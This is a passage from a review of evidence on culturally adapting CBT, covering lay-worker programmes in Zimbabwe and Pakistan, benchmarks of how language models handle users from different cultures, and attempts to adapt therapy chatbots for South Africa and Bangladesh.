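| Arundell and colleagues | An active treatment of any kind | 0.43 |
| Tong and colleagues | Other trials, of therapy without adaptation | −0.23 |

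The result from Hall and colleagues looks the most relevant, because only the adaptation should differ between the groups. But all nine studies were American, and the treatments they tested included family therapy, social skills training and parent training. Hall and colleagues label only one of the nine treatments as CBT, and one other as exposure therapy. The confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.90. This is reasonable evidence that adapting a treatment can help minority clients in the United States, but very weak evidence that adapting CBT helps people in Pakistan.

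Publication bias probably inflates these numbers too. Hall and colleagues found signs of it in their data. In *Cultural adaptations and therapist multicultural competence*, which covers 99 studies of adapted treatments, correcting for it lowered the average effect from 0.50 to 0.35.

Tong and colleagues found the reverse. After they removed trials with extremely large effects, therapies adapted to the local setting had an effect of 0.67 and unadapted ones 0.90. This comparison is weaker than the others because it is between separate trials, each with its own clients and control group. Teams careful enough to adapt a therapy may also have run stricter trials, which tend to find smaller effects. Still, unadapted therapy clearly did not fail in these countries.

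The Beck Institute's *Culturally Adapted CBT Shows Superior Outcomes for Depression and Anxiety* summarises a 2026 review of 41 earlier reviews. Its claims are stronger than the results justify, because only eight of the 41 reviews reported an overall effect. The institute also has an interest in favourable findings, since it trains therapists in CBT, including its cultural adaptation. Adaptation probably adds a small to moderate benefit for minority clients in Western countries, but its benefit elsewhere is unknown.

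### Changing the explanation of illness

Benish and colleagues also tested several possible reasons why some adapted therapies did better than others. The only one that held up was whether the therapy had adapted its explanation of the client's illness. Therapies that had done this did better by about 0.21 standard deviations.

They called this explanation the "illness myth", a term from the psychiatrist Jerome Frank. *Humanism as a common factor* explains that Frank used "myth" to mean that something other than the explanation's scientific basis makes it helpful, and that he did not intend the word as an insult.

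A therapist could start from the eldest son's own explanation for his tight chest, which is that he is letting people down. She could tell him that a heavy duty weighs on the body, and that deciding what he can send this month and telling his sister will lighten it. The steps might be much the same as in standard CBT, but he would already believe the reason for taking them.

The finding supports the common-factors prediction that a therapy works better when the client believes its explanation. It isn't proof, because nobody randomly assigned clients to an adapted or unadapted explanation, and the teams that adapted it may have been more thorough in other ways too. Wampold is the leading advocate of the theory that predicts this result, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would be valuable.

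Arundell and colleagues point instead to how a service is organised. Trials that changed this, for example by moving sessions to clients' homes or altering their length, had larger effects (0.76) than trials that did not (0.39). Changes to content made no significant difference, but 47 of the 51 trials had changed the content, which left only four for comparison. The analysis also did not separate the explanation of illness from other content, so both findings could well be true.

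Existing trials make the question hard to settle because most teams change several things at once. They also tend to keep the therapy's original explanation of the patient's problems. *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments* reviewed 20 trials for depression and found that teams mostly changed the language, the setting and the person delivering the treatment, and left its content largely unchanged.

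### Three programmes delivered by lay workers

Some of the most persuasive evidence comes from countries with too few therapists to deliver CBT in the usual way. Researchers there trained community members without mental health qualifications to provide short, structured therapies, and tested these therapies in large trials.

The Friendship Bench began in Harare, Zimbabwe, where lay workers meet clients on benches outside primary care clinics. It uses problem-solving therapy, a relative of CBT in which the client picks one manageable problem and plans practical steps to deal with it. *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011) reports the pilot, in which the workers received eight days of training. *The Friendship Bench programme* (Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues, 2015) describes the protocol for the main trial, which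 randomly selected 24 of 42 clinics. Each clinic offered either the Friendship Bench or an improved version of usual care.

In a trial published in 2008, Atif Rahman and colleagues tested Thinking Healthy, a CBT programme for depressed mothers, in rural Pakistan. Government health workers, who already visited families at home, delivered the programme during pregnancy and the baby's first year. In the control areas, health workers not trained in the programme made the same number of visits.

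The World Health Organization developed the third programme, Problem Management Plus, for people in poor or crisis-affected places. Over five weekly sessions, a lay helper teaches slow breathing, problem-solving, getting active again and drawing on other people's support. Rahman and colleagues tested it in Peshawar, a Pakistani city with a long history of violence, and published their results in 2016.

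| Programme | Participants | Result with the programme | Result in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship Bench | 573 adults | 14% had symptoms of depression after six months | 50% |
| Thinking Healthy | 903 mothers | 23% had major depression six months after the birth | 53% |
| Problem Management Plus | 346 adults | Average depression score of 6.3 out of 21 after three months | 9.3 |

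These are large differences. The Friendship Bench also reduced anxiety and disability, and helped people with suicidal thoughts about as much as it helped others, according to *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises*. In the Thinking Healthy trial, mothers in both groups were visited, so attention alone is unlikely to explain the result, although the trained workers may have been more motivated.

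Later reviews are mostly favourable but more modest. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for reducing depressive symptoms*, published in 2026, found that most therapies in 11 trials with 4,809 participants significantly reduced depression during pregnancy or after birth, though results varied by setting. *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* covered only programmes that help people return to rewarding activities. Across six trials, the benefit was 0.28 standard deviations, and the evidence was low quality.

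The programmes also differ in how much of CBT they use. Problem Management Plus leaves out cognitive restructuring because its designers expected behavioural techniques to be easier for lay helpers to teach and for clients to learn. The Friendship Bench focuses on problem-solving. Of the three, only Thinking Healthy works directly on unhelpful thoughts, using pictures to show mothers alternative ways of thinking. The trials are therefore strong evidence that CBT's practical techniques can work outside the West, but weaker evidence that cognitive restructuring can.

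Therapies other than CBT and its relatives have also worked outside the West. In a 2003 trial in rural Uganda, Paul Bolton and colleagues tested group interpersonal therapy, which focuses on grief, conflict and changes in people's roles. Afterwards, 6.5% of treated participants had major depression, compared with 54.7% of the control group. *Cultural adaptation of psychological interventions for people with mental disorders*, a review of programmes that lay workers delivered in Africa, also includes interpersonal therapy. This fits the evidence that different schools of therapy get similar results on average, though none of these trials compared them directly.

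### What local people changed

The Friendship Bench teams changed the therapy's vocabulary as well as its setting. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* lists the steps' Shona names as *kuvhura pfungwa* (opening the mind), *kusimudzira* (uplifting) and *kusimbisa* (strengthening). In the first step, the client talks through her problems and selects one. Opening the mind and settling on one problem makes sense as a cure to someone who believes she is ill from thinking too much, whereas "treatment for depression" might not. Dixon Chibanda, the psychiatrist who founded the programme, has said he wanted to call it the Mental Health Bench until the lay workers, many of them grandmothers, told him nobody would come.

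In Pakistan, the Thinking Healthy team found that families were wary of treatment for a mother's mental illness but welcomed help for her baby. The team therefore presented the programme as a way to raise a healthy child and invited relatives to support it. The mother still learned to notice unhelpful thoughts, but for a purpose that her husband and mother-in-law shared. This answers much of the independent-self critique in practice, because the therapy kept its techniques without assuming that a client seeks help for herself alone.

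Other teams made the family part of the treatment. A six-session version of CBT tested in Lahore, in one of the trials Wakif and colleagues analysed, combined thought exercises with family support, Urdu terms and local stories. In rural Sichuan, lay workers used proverbs and asked older clients about bodily symptoms at each session. Cambodian refugees in Massachusetts often feared that dizziness on standing up, or a sore neck, meant something was about to go badly wrong in their bodies. Their therapist treated those fears as the centre of the problem and added stretching to the usual CBT exercises.

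Local knowledge shaped all these programmes, but most still started from a Western therapy. Hall and colleagues call this top-down adaptation and contrast it with bottom-up treatments, which start from a community's own concerns. Only four of their 78 studies tested bottom-up treatments. The average effect in those four was 0.34, with an interval from −0.42 to 1.10, so the evidence can't show whether starting locally works better or worse.

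### What human delivery contributed

None of these trials separated the effect of the therapy from that of the therapist. The Cambodian programme is an extreme case because one therapist, who spoke several languages and knew the culture well, treated every participant in its studies. Hall and colleagues suggest that his cultural competence may partly account for the large effects.

Shared ethnicity seems to matter less than one might expect. In American studies, Hall and colleagues found nearly the same effect where researchers had tried to match therapists to clients by ethnicity (0.63) as where therapists of colour worked without matching (0.65). A helper's knowledge and actions may matter more than her background. A Friendship Bench worker can visit a client at home in the later sessions, see how the household lives, and introduce her to a weekly circle of people who have had similar troubles.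 *Delivering low-intensity psychological interventions in low- and middle-income countries* (Kurniawan, Nova and colleagues, 2026) reviews lay workers' accounts of the work, including its emotional demands.

Researchers are only beginning to separate these ingredients. *Towards person-centered care in global mental health* notes that nearly all such trials compare a whole package with little or no treatment, so they cannot show which part worked. It counts the counsellor's attitude among the foundations all the packages share. Papola, Patel and Barbui (2025), in *Dismantling task-sharing psychosocial interventions to personalize care*, describe a project to break the programmes' manuals into components and estimate what each adds.

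There is some evidence that adapted therapy can work without a therapist. Arundell and colleagues found nine trials of adapted self-help, with an average effect of 0.71, though seven of them compared it with a waiting list or no treatment. Technology can also take over part of a lay worker's job. In the 2026 review of depression around childbirth, remission rates were at least as good when local mothers delivered Thinking Healthy with digital support as when health workers delivered it. A chatbot that replaced the mother who holds the sessions could keep the exercises, the language and the pictures, but the client would lose a visitor who knows her family. No trial has measured how much of the benefit depends on that visitor.

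## How well do language models respond to clients from different cultures?

A lay worker in Harare or Lahore usually speaks the client's language and knows what local families expect of a daughter or an eldest son. A language model has only the client's messages. Clients seldom say what their culture is, and two people from the same town may want opposite things, so the model has to infer what matters to each client from what they write.

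Most tests of how well language models respond to clients from different cultures have used general models without a therapy prompt. When a model fails without that prompt, CBT can't be the cause, but a CBT chatbot built on the same model would probably start with the same weakness.

### Picking up cues from a conversation

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice cultural cues and adjust their health advice. They invented 60 users, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. For each culture, they took a list of values and health norms from Mosaica, a reference that experts compile from community interviews. Several norms concern mental health. The Burmese list includes describing distress as "thinking too much", much as Shona speakers do with *kufungisisa*, and the Afghan and Chinese lists include expressing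 distress through physical symptoms.

Not every Afghan follows every Afghan norm, so the researchers gave each user a random set of values, scoring a value +1 if the user holds it and −1 if not. Each norm depends on one or more values. The user follows the norm if the average score of those values is above zero, avoids it if the average is below zero, and is neutral if it is zero. For example, letting a husband or father make medical decisions depends on family duty and religious observance. A woman who holds both values follows the norm, a woman who holds neither avoids it, and a woman who holds only one is neutral.

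GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 past conversations between each user and an assistant. In these, the user might open with *Namaste* or mention halal food, but does not name her country or culture. Each model received this history and answered 52 questions from real health forums for each user, a total of 3,120 combinations of user and question. GPT-5.2 also wrote a checklist for each user, with a recommendation for every norm the user follows or avoids, and counted how many recommendations each reply met.

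This produces two rates. The follow rate is how often a reply accommodates a norm that the user follows, and the avoid rate is how often it suits a user who avoids the norm. The cultural competence score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × follow × avoid / (follow + avoid)

With the conversation history, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 0.065 and an avoid rate of 0.517. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / 0.582, or 0.115, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.291. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower rate, so a model can't score well by suiting only one kind of user.

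| Model | Follow rate with history | Avoid rate with history | Score with history | Score with norms stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.065 | 0.517 | 0.115 | 0.309 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.049 | 0.453 | 0.088 | 0.318 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.044 | 0.460 | 0.080 | 0.255 |
| Llama 90B | 0.026 | 0.379 | 0.049 | 0.185 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.062 | 0.437 | 0.109 | 0.009 |

Qwen's last score says little about culture, because the model often produced no answer at all when it received extra context.

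The models' seemingly good avoid rates depend little on information about the user. When GPT-5.2 saw only the health question, its avoid rate was already 0.473. A reply that never mentions relatives, herbal remedies or fasting automatically suits someone who wants none of them. Reading 18 conversations raised the avoid rate by only 0.044 and the follow rate by 0.030, so the model barely changed its advice in response to what the user had said. Varadarajan and colleagues also conclude that the models seem to resist stereotypes mainly because their usual answers are Western.

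Missing the cultural cues is only part of the problem. GPT-5.2's score rose to 0.172 when the researchers told the models to go through the cues step by step before answering, and to 0.309 when they stated each user's norms outright. Even with the norms stated, GPT-5.2 accommodated only 22% of the norms that users followed.

The models scored lowest with Afghan users, averaging 0.088. The researchers suspect that the models' training text represents Afghans poorly. The list of norms may also partly explain the low score, since one Afghan norm is a preference for a female-sounding voice on sensitive matters, which a written reply can hardly provide. With Afghan users, the models scored slightly higher on relationships and mental health than on other topics, but still poorly.

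### How far to trust these scores

Mental health is only one of the benchmark's 12 health topics. The benchmark also scores single answers to forum questions. A counsellor unsure whether the woman who turned down the job wanted her parents involved could ask her, but the benchmark doesn't allow for her reply.

The checklists probably make the follow rates look worse than they should. The researchers chose questions that GPT-5.2 considered relevant to more than 90% of the norms, and they scored each reply against every norm that the user followed or avoided. An answer about a rash would be strange if it also covered halal food, Ramadan, modesty, confidentiality and the husband's opinion. A good doctor might score poorly too, but no doctors answered the questions for comparison.

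GPT-5.2 had too many roles in the study, since it wrote the histories and the checklists, judged the replies, and was one of the models tested. On 50 replies that people also scored, it agreed with one annotator 64% of the time and with the other 62%, while the two annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because two judges who each marked a random 70% of items as unmet would still agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and GPT-5.2 marked about 70% of items as unmet in its own replies.

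The paper also contains two errors. It gives GPT-5.2's score without conversation history as 0.036, but the two rates it reports produce 0.065, so adding the history less than doubled the score rather than tripling it. The text also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models, but the results are for DeepSeek-R1.

The exact scores are therefore unreliable, but the main finding is better supported. All five models had follow rates below 7% with the history, and the comparison with and without it used the same judge and checklists. A judging error could hide a large improvement only if it affected the two conditions differently.

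Using real people's cases would avoid some of these problems. For *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) collected 625 such cases from Bangladesh. The cases came from Facebook posts, a television advice programme and student questionnaires, but the main aim was to test a way of adapting models.

### Expressing and recognising emotions

Therapists also need to judge what a client is likely to feel and how openly she will show it. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 people from an earlier study, half of them European American and half Latin American. The participants had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Psychologists call emotions engaging if they draw people together, as friendliness and guilt do, and disengaging if they assert the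 individual, as pride and anger do. The Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the European Americans said the reverse.

The researchers asked each model to answer as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile, and repeated every question 190 times. All six models gave the American persona the Latin American pattern, with more friendliness and guilt than pride and anger. They also misrepresented the Western group, then, which complicates the idea that models simply default to Western culture. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training models to be pleasant might explain this pattern.

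The models' answers were also too uniform. One measure of variety is how many points of a six-point scale a group effectively uses, from 1 if everyone gives the same answer to 6 if the answers are spread evenly. The Americans used 4.9 points and the models playing them used 2.8. For Mexico the figures were 5.3 and 3.3. Making the models' output more random did not consistently bring it closer to the human pattern.

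Role-playing a person is a different task from advising one, so these results don't show that the models would give Americans or Mexicans bad advice. They matter more directly to developers who test chatbots on simulated clients, because a hundred simulated Mexican clients who react in nearly the same way provide much less evidence than a hundred real ones would.

Recognising emotions is closer to what a therapist does. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models short scenarios in seven languages and asked them to choose from 14 emotions. The answer can depend on culture. White lanterns, for instance, suggest mourning to many East Asian readers but may seem peaceful or festive to others. At least five native speakers of each language labelled every scenario, and the majority label counted as correct.

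On the text-only scenarios, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 47% across the languages. It was right 58% of the time in English, 46% in Swahili and 36% in Japanese. Random guessing would score about 7%, so its answers clearly reflect some of these differences. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only scenarios for which leading models predicted different emotions in different languages. Models should do better on ordinary situations, where most cultures would agree. A model that misses the majority's answer may still have chosen what one or two of the native speakers felt.

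### Does it help to use the client's language?

Translating a chatbot for a new country, as companies often do, may not help it understand users there better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues first questioned the Mexican and Chilean personas in Spanish, then repeated the test in English. All six models came closer to the real Latin Americans in English. The researchers scored each model from −1 to +1 on each of eight human patterns, and the totals were 1 to 4 points higher in English. They suggest that the models learned more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish text.

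Dai and colleagues found that, on scenarios with pictures, the model Gemma 3 27B matched Japanese people's answers less often when prompted in Japanese (30%) than in English (44%) or Arabic (39%).

In *CULEMO*, an earlier emotion benchmark (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), models often did better when an English prompt named the country than when the prompt was in the local language. For Mexico, however, several models did as well or slightly better in Spanish, including GPT-4 (65% against 64%). The best language probably depends on the model and the task, so a company would have to test each version separately.

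Switching languages can also lead a model to express attitudes that a therapist would not want. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same material in English and Chinese. Both models generally expressed more stigma about mental illness in Chinese. On a scale that measures whether seeking help would make a person think less of themselves, GPT-4o's average rose from 2.33 in English to 2.86 in Chinese. In Chinese, GPT-4o also recognised fewer stigmatising conversations (43%, compared with 47% in English), and both models more often underestimated how depressed the writers of social media posts were.

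Some of the difference could come from translation, because the Chinese posts were translated from English and may have lost some force. If the effect is real, though, a Chinese speaker could describe her depression accurately and get a milder assessment than an English speaker with the same symptoms. Xu and Hu link the difference to attitudes towards mental illness in Chinese society. Matching a client's culture therefore doesn't always improve a model's response, particularly when shame is already keeping her from seeking help.

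### What users say

Users noticed some of these problems early. For *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people around the world who had used chatbots for mental health support. Jiho, a 23-year-old in South Korea, found ChatGPT helpful but not good at reflecting Korean culture, and said using it was "like chatting with a person in California". Aditi, in India, said the chatbot's advice assumed Western family relationships and would not have worked in her family.

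Umar, in Nigeria, objected to being sent to a therapist when there were hardly any where he lived. He said the first thing a Nigerian would suggest is prayer. His complaint was about access to care as well as culture. Even a chatbot that understood Nigerian religious life perfectly would be wrong to recommend a service he couldn't reach.

Several people wrote to a chatbot in English although they would rather have described their feelings in another language. A chatbot adapted to only one culture would not suit Mina or Firuza, who both live in South Korea. Mina said ChatGPT's Korean read like a translation, but she valued its American outlook because it accepted her as a bisexual woman, while her parents made hostile remarks about LGBTQ people. Firuza, who is from Central Asia, saw two psychologists, one who understood how people in her home country think about distress and one who understood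 her life in Korea.

These interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. Song and colleagues recruited partly from online forums for chatbot enthusiasts, and the models their participants used are long out of date. However, the complaints about family advice resemble what Varadarajan and colleagues measured two years later, and the practitioners in Iftikhar and colleagues' study saw similar misreadings in CBT sessions.

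Message logs cover many more users but contain less information about each one. In *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, Chin, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed 152,783 messages about sadness or depression sent to SimSimi between 2016 and 2020. SimSimi is a chatbot for casual conversation that picks its replies from a database its users have filled. The users came from three Western countries (Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) and five Asian ones (India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand).

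The differences between the two groups were mostly small. The Asian users asked for help with their mood in 8.2% of messages and the Western users in 6.8%, according to a classifier that was right about two thirds of the time. In an analysis of word use in five of the countries, words for sadness made up 28.6% of the text from Malaysia and the Philippines and 28.1% of the Western text. The Western users wrote more about mental health (3.4% of words, compared with 1.9%).

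Sangha and colleagues cite Chin and colleagues' study as evidence that Asian users prefer family harmony, but the study did not report such a preference. Words about family were about equally common in both groups. The idea that Asian users abandon chatbots because the chatbots rarely propose family solutions therefore loses its main support, although it could still be true.

The messages are also unrepresentative of Asian users in general. All were in English, and the researchers selected them by searching for words such as "sad" and "depress". The search would miss people who described their depression as headaches and tiredness, and cultural differences in expressing distress may be greatest among them.

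### When a model assumes too much

A model that gives more weight to culture can make the opposite mistake and treat a client as a typical member of a group. Suppose the woman who turned down the job mentions where her parents come from, and the chatbot replies that family harmony matters in her culture and suggests she reconsider. Some women from that background would welcome this, but she may have come for help standing by her decision, in which case the chatbot would be siding with her parents because of where they were born.

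Averages can hide this error. In a constructed example, four men from the eldest son's village rate from 0 to 10 how much their parents' approval should count when they make a decision. They answer 2, 3, 9 and 10, an average of 6. A model that assumes 6 for each man gets the average exactly right but is off by 3 or 4 points for every man.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) describes this problem in real models, using 2,000 synthetic conversations about careers and investments and checking the results on 80 real ones. Models stereotyped less when information about a person was spread through a conversation than when they received a short demographic label. This is a reason to let a chatbot learn about a client gradually rather than start with a form that asks for nationality and religion. This effect has not been tested in therapy, where clients may reveal much more about themselves.

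When Varadarajan and colleagues told the models in the health benchmark which norms each user followed and avoided, the follow rates rose in four of the five models, but the avoid rates fell in all five compared with using the conversation history. GPT-5.2's avoid rate fell only slightly, while DeepSeek-R1's dropped from 0.460 to 0.277. Qwen's fall is hard to interpret because many of its answers were missing. Perhaps mentioning a norm makes a model more likely to apply it, even to someone who rejects it, though the researchers did not test this explanation. A developer who adds a list of cultural norms to a prompt should check how the model responds to clients who don't follow them.

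Inventing users carries some risk of stereotyping. The researchers avoided making every Afghan user traditional by assigning each value independently at random. But a real person's religious and family values often go together, so some of the 60 users may not resemble any real person.

Developers of simulated clients have started to write rules against stereotypes. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes simulated patients whose culture must show in their story and vary within each group. However, the researchers did not match reviewers to the cultures they were reviewing, and a reviewer without that background may miss a stereotype that a member of the group would notice.

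### Would newer models do better?

Of the models in these tests, OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 models, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet have newer successors. No health benchmark results seem to be available for the companies' current models, so the scores describe what models could do up to early 2026.

There is some reason to expect progress. With conversation history, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5, two of the newer models on the benchmark, scored highest, and Llama 90B, one of the older ones, scored lowest. But even the top two accommodated only about 6% of the norms that users followed. Current models would need to improve a great deal, and in more than reasoning, because most replies ignored the norms even when they were stated outright and models didn't have to infer them.

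Larger models may also score better by stereotyping more strongly. *Alignment by Stereotyping* found that the larger version in the Llama and Qwen families matched people's values better in this way, while its own default culture became weaker. A company that reports better cultural alignment for a new model should therefore show separate results for clients who depart from their group's norms, since they are the most likely to be worse off.

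## Can a system built on one therapy be adapted to another culture?

A company can adapt its CBT chatbot for people in Lahore or Johannesburg without waiting for a model that understands those places better. It can change the exercises, the instructions, the training dialogues or the people who design the system. Therapists have adapted CBT for other cultures for decades, and most developers use their checklist.

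### Bernal's eight domains

In 1995 the psychologist Guillermo Bernal and colleagues published a framework for adapting therapy to Hispanic clients, and researchers have since used it for many other groups. The framework lists eight domains that a team should consider. The definitions below follow *Meaning-centered psychotherapy for Chinese caregivers of patients with advanced cancer*. The examples are invented and describe a chatbot for the eldest son who can no longer send home as much money.

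| Domain | What it covers | Example for the eldest son | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Wording that sounds natural to the client | "Tight chest" instead of "anxiety" | Surface |
| Persons | How similarities and differences between client and therapist affect their relationship | The chatbot speaks as a respectful health worker | Surface |
| Metaphors | Familiar sayings and stories | A proverb about sharing a load | Surface |
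| Content | Values, customs and traditions | Questions about what an eldest son owes his siblings | Either |
| Methods | How the treatment proceeds | Voice messages instead of written records | Either |
| Context | Social, economic and political circumstances | Questions about his hours and his debt | Either |
| Concepts | The theory of the problem | Duty weighs on the body | Deep |
| Goals | What the treatment is for | A payment he can keep up and his family accepts | Deep |

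Surface adaptation changes language, names and examples, while deep adaptation changes the treatment's goals, concepts and explanation of distress. The sorting in the last column is approximate because the domains overlap. For example, a proverb about a shared load is a surface change, but it also hints at why the client feels ill.

Teams least often adapt the deeper elements of a therapy, such as its goals and its explanation of illness. *A systematic review culturally adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CaCBT) for Arabic-speaking populations* (Driouach, Badea and Martin, 2026) found that 11 of 13 studies adapted the language, but few explicitly addressed goals or deeper processes. *Cultural Adaptations, Efficacy, and Acceptability of Psychological Interventions for Mental Health*, a review of treatments for refugees, found that every CBT-based treatment had adapted language, but fewer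 than half had adapted goals. Yet in trials with human therapists, adapting the explanation of illness was the only change that Benish and colleagues could link to better results.

### One exercise in three versions

Suppose an eldest son tells a chatbot that he has failed his family. The table shows how cognitive restructuring might go in its standard form and after each kind of adaptation.

| Step | Standard CBT | Surface adaptation | Deep adaptation |
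|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How you interpret the smaller payment affects how you feel. | The same, in his language, with a story about a worker abroad | A duty feels heavier when you carry it in silence. |
| Question | What is the evidence for and against this thought? | What makes you say that? What would a friend from home point out? | How would your mother and sister see what you have done this year? How does your silence affect them? |
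| New thought | I have sent less, but I have not failed. | The same, in everyday words | We are having a hard year, and I am still doing my part. |
| Next step | Ring home and see whether the feared reaction comes. | The same, but called an exercise | Tell your sister first, and agree with her what you can send. |

*The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments* reports that teams replaced the word "homework" with "therapeutic exercise", which is a surface change.

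With the surface version, he would be more likely to understand the exercise and less likely to feel that it was meant for someone else. The deep version changes his goal, because it ends with an agreement between two people. It also carries a risk that the standard version does not, since asking his mother how she sees him could make him feel worse if she really does think he has failed.

### Can AI do the adapting?

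*Patient-Oriented Research to Improve Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* reports that Canadians have more than 450 ethnic and cultural origins, and calls adapting every element of a therapy for all of them extremely challenging, if not impossible. A language model that could produce a good first draft of each adaptation would therefore be useful.

Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, tested this with two Swedish texts from online CBT programmes. One taught exposure, or gradually facing what one fears, and the other taught readers to identify automatic thoughts, an early step in cognitive restructuring. They prompted AI to act as a licensed psychologist, translate the texts into Arabic and adapt them using Bernal's eight domains. A clinical psychologist with a Syrian background and experience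 of such work received the same instructions, except for the one to act as a psychologist.

The researchers then recruited 128 Arabic-speaking migrants and refugees, most living in Sweden or Denmark. Each person read two of the four adapted texts without knowing who had written them. They rated each text on five statements about cultural relevance, for a total score between 5 and 25.

On the first text people read, the AI versions averaged 18.5 and the psychologist's averaged 16.4. The difference was statistically significant (*P* = .02), and authorship accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.045). On the second, the AI versions averaged 18.2 and the psychologist's 17.9, which is no real difference. Readers found the AI and human texts about equally acceptable both times.

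The safest reading is that the AI matched the psychologist. Demetry and colleagues made four main comparisons between AI and human texts (two measures, each taken twice), and only one showed a significant difference. That difference would not remain significant under a common correction for running four tests, which requires a *P* value below .0125.

Several features of the experiment limit what developers can take from it:

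- Nobody rated a plain translation, so the experiment can't show that either adaptation was an improvement on one.
- The researchers excluded 453 of the 581 people who completed the survey, either because they were not Arabic-speaking migrants or refugees or because they finished in under ten minutes. If many were Arabic speakers who read quickly, the results describe only slower readers.
- About three quarters of the remaining raters had a university degree, and the researchers did not recruit them as patients. A text can feel familiar to such readers without helping someone who is depressed.
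- One psychologist represented all human experts, and another might have written better or worse texts.
- Arabic is a large language with plenty of text for a model to learn from. The same prompt might work less well in Shona.

AI could save only part of the psychologist's 4.5 hours, because two of them went on reviewing and proofreading, and a careful team would still want a person to check the AI's version. Drafting is also a small part of a thorough adaptation. *Reducing suicidal ideation among Turkish migrants* used six focus groups and seven interviews, involving 38 Turkish-speaking lay people and four professionals, to adapt an online programme in the Netherlands and Britain. AI can speed up the writing, but it can't supply the participants' knowledge of their own lives.

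### Rewriting CBT through Ubuntu

A chatbot writes new sentences for each client, so its developers can't adapt and check every line in advance as they could with a fixed text. They have to adapt what the model tends to say. *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this for South Africa using the ethic of Ubuntu, which it summarises in three principles: connectedness to others, competency in contributing to the community, and consciousness of oneself and one's place in it.

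The Ubuntu adaptation changes two CBT techniques. Behavioural activation, which helps people return to rewarding activities, often involves suggestions such as exercise, journaling or a hobby. The Ubuntu version favours time with family, prayer and community life. In cognitive restructuring, the chatbot still asks for evidence, but it also asks how the client's family might see the situation and how the client's thoughts and actions affect other people. The surface changes include a familiar name for the chatbot, Karabo, as well as simple English and everyday words such as "tired" or "discouraged" in place of clinical terms.

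To train the model, Forane and colleagues took the synthetic English CBT dialogues in CACTUS and cut them down to 5,711 cases, each a short exchange between client and counsellor. An older GPT model then rewrote the counsellor's replies in five steps:

1. It added Ubuntu principles.
2. It simplified the English.
3. It replaced clinical terms with descriptions of physical experience.
4. It added Bible verses to some replies where it judged they would help.
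5. It added proverbs to some replies, drawn from a list of 100 African proverbs.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the rewritten conversations. They acknowledge that the Ubuntu language in these conversations came from a model trained mostly on Western text. The clients' messages were also left unchanged, so the clients still express the kind of negative thoughts that CBT is designed to address. A more basic problem is that the paper's description of the first step defines the "3Cs" as control, commitment and challenge, which it attributes to therapy and resilience models, instead of as the three Ubuntu principles. If the GPT model that did the rewriting was given this definition, part of the training data teaches something other than Ubuntu.

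Three psychologists rated samples of the rewritten dialogues. Out of 5, they gave the first three steps an average of 3.82 and the proverbs 3.86, but the Bible verses only 2.36.

The researchers then tested the chatbot on nine invented cases. In one, which resembles the eldest son's, the user is the eldest child and main earner, just out of school, with a heavy chest and a sense of failing the family. Karabo repeatedly suggested talking to someone trusted and proposed balancing family duties with looking after oneself. In another case, a user feared being cast out by their family. Karabo advised doing what made the user happy, even if it didn't match what others wanted. Forane and colleagues note that a reply based on Ubuntu would have explored ways to work with the family. Although the chatbot had Ubuntu in both its training data and its prompt, it still gave the individualist advice that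 the project set out to replace.

The study did not test the original GPT-4o mini on the same cases, so the effect of the fine-tuning is unknown. Automated scores for naturalness, clarity and coherence were mostly above 0.9 out of 1, but they don't measure cultural fit. No real users tried the system. The framework is best read as a detailed proposal, and its most useful part may be the rewritten questions, which other teams could test without fine-tuning.

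Those questions need testing with people whose families are part of the problem. The woman who turned down the job already knows how her parents see her decision, so a chatbot that asks her to consider their view may repeat the pressure she wanted to talk about.

### Prompting models for Bangladesh

Prompting takes fewer resources than fine-tuning, and Faria and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of its effects. Two licensed psychologists wrote replies in Bangla to 188 of the study's 625 Bangladeshi cases, and three models answered the other 437. The researchers compared three prompts. The simplest gave no examples, and the second included examples of the psychologists' replies. The third also told the model to act as a compassionate, culturally aware adviser and to reason step by step about the person's feelings and circumstances before answering.

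Another model, Grok 4, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on empathy, cultural appropriateness, clarity and ethics. The table gives the average scores for cultural appropriateness, the models' weakest area throughout.

| Model | No examples | Examples | Examples, role and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
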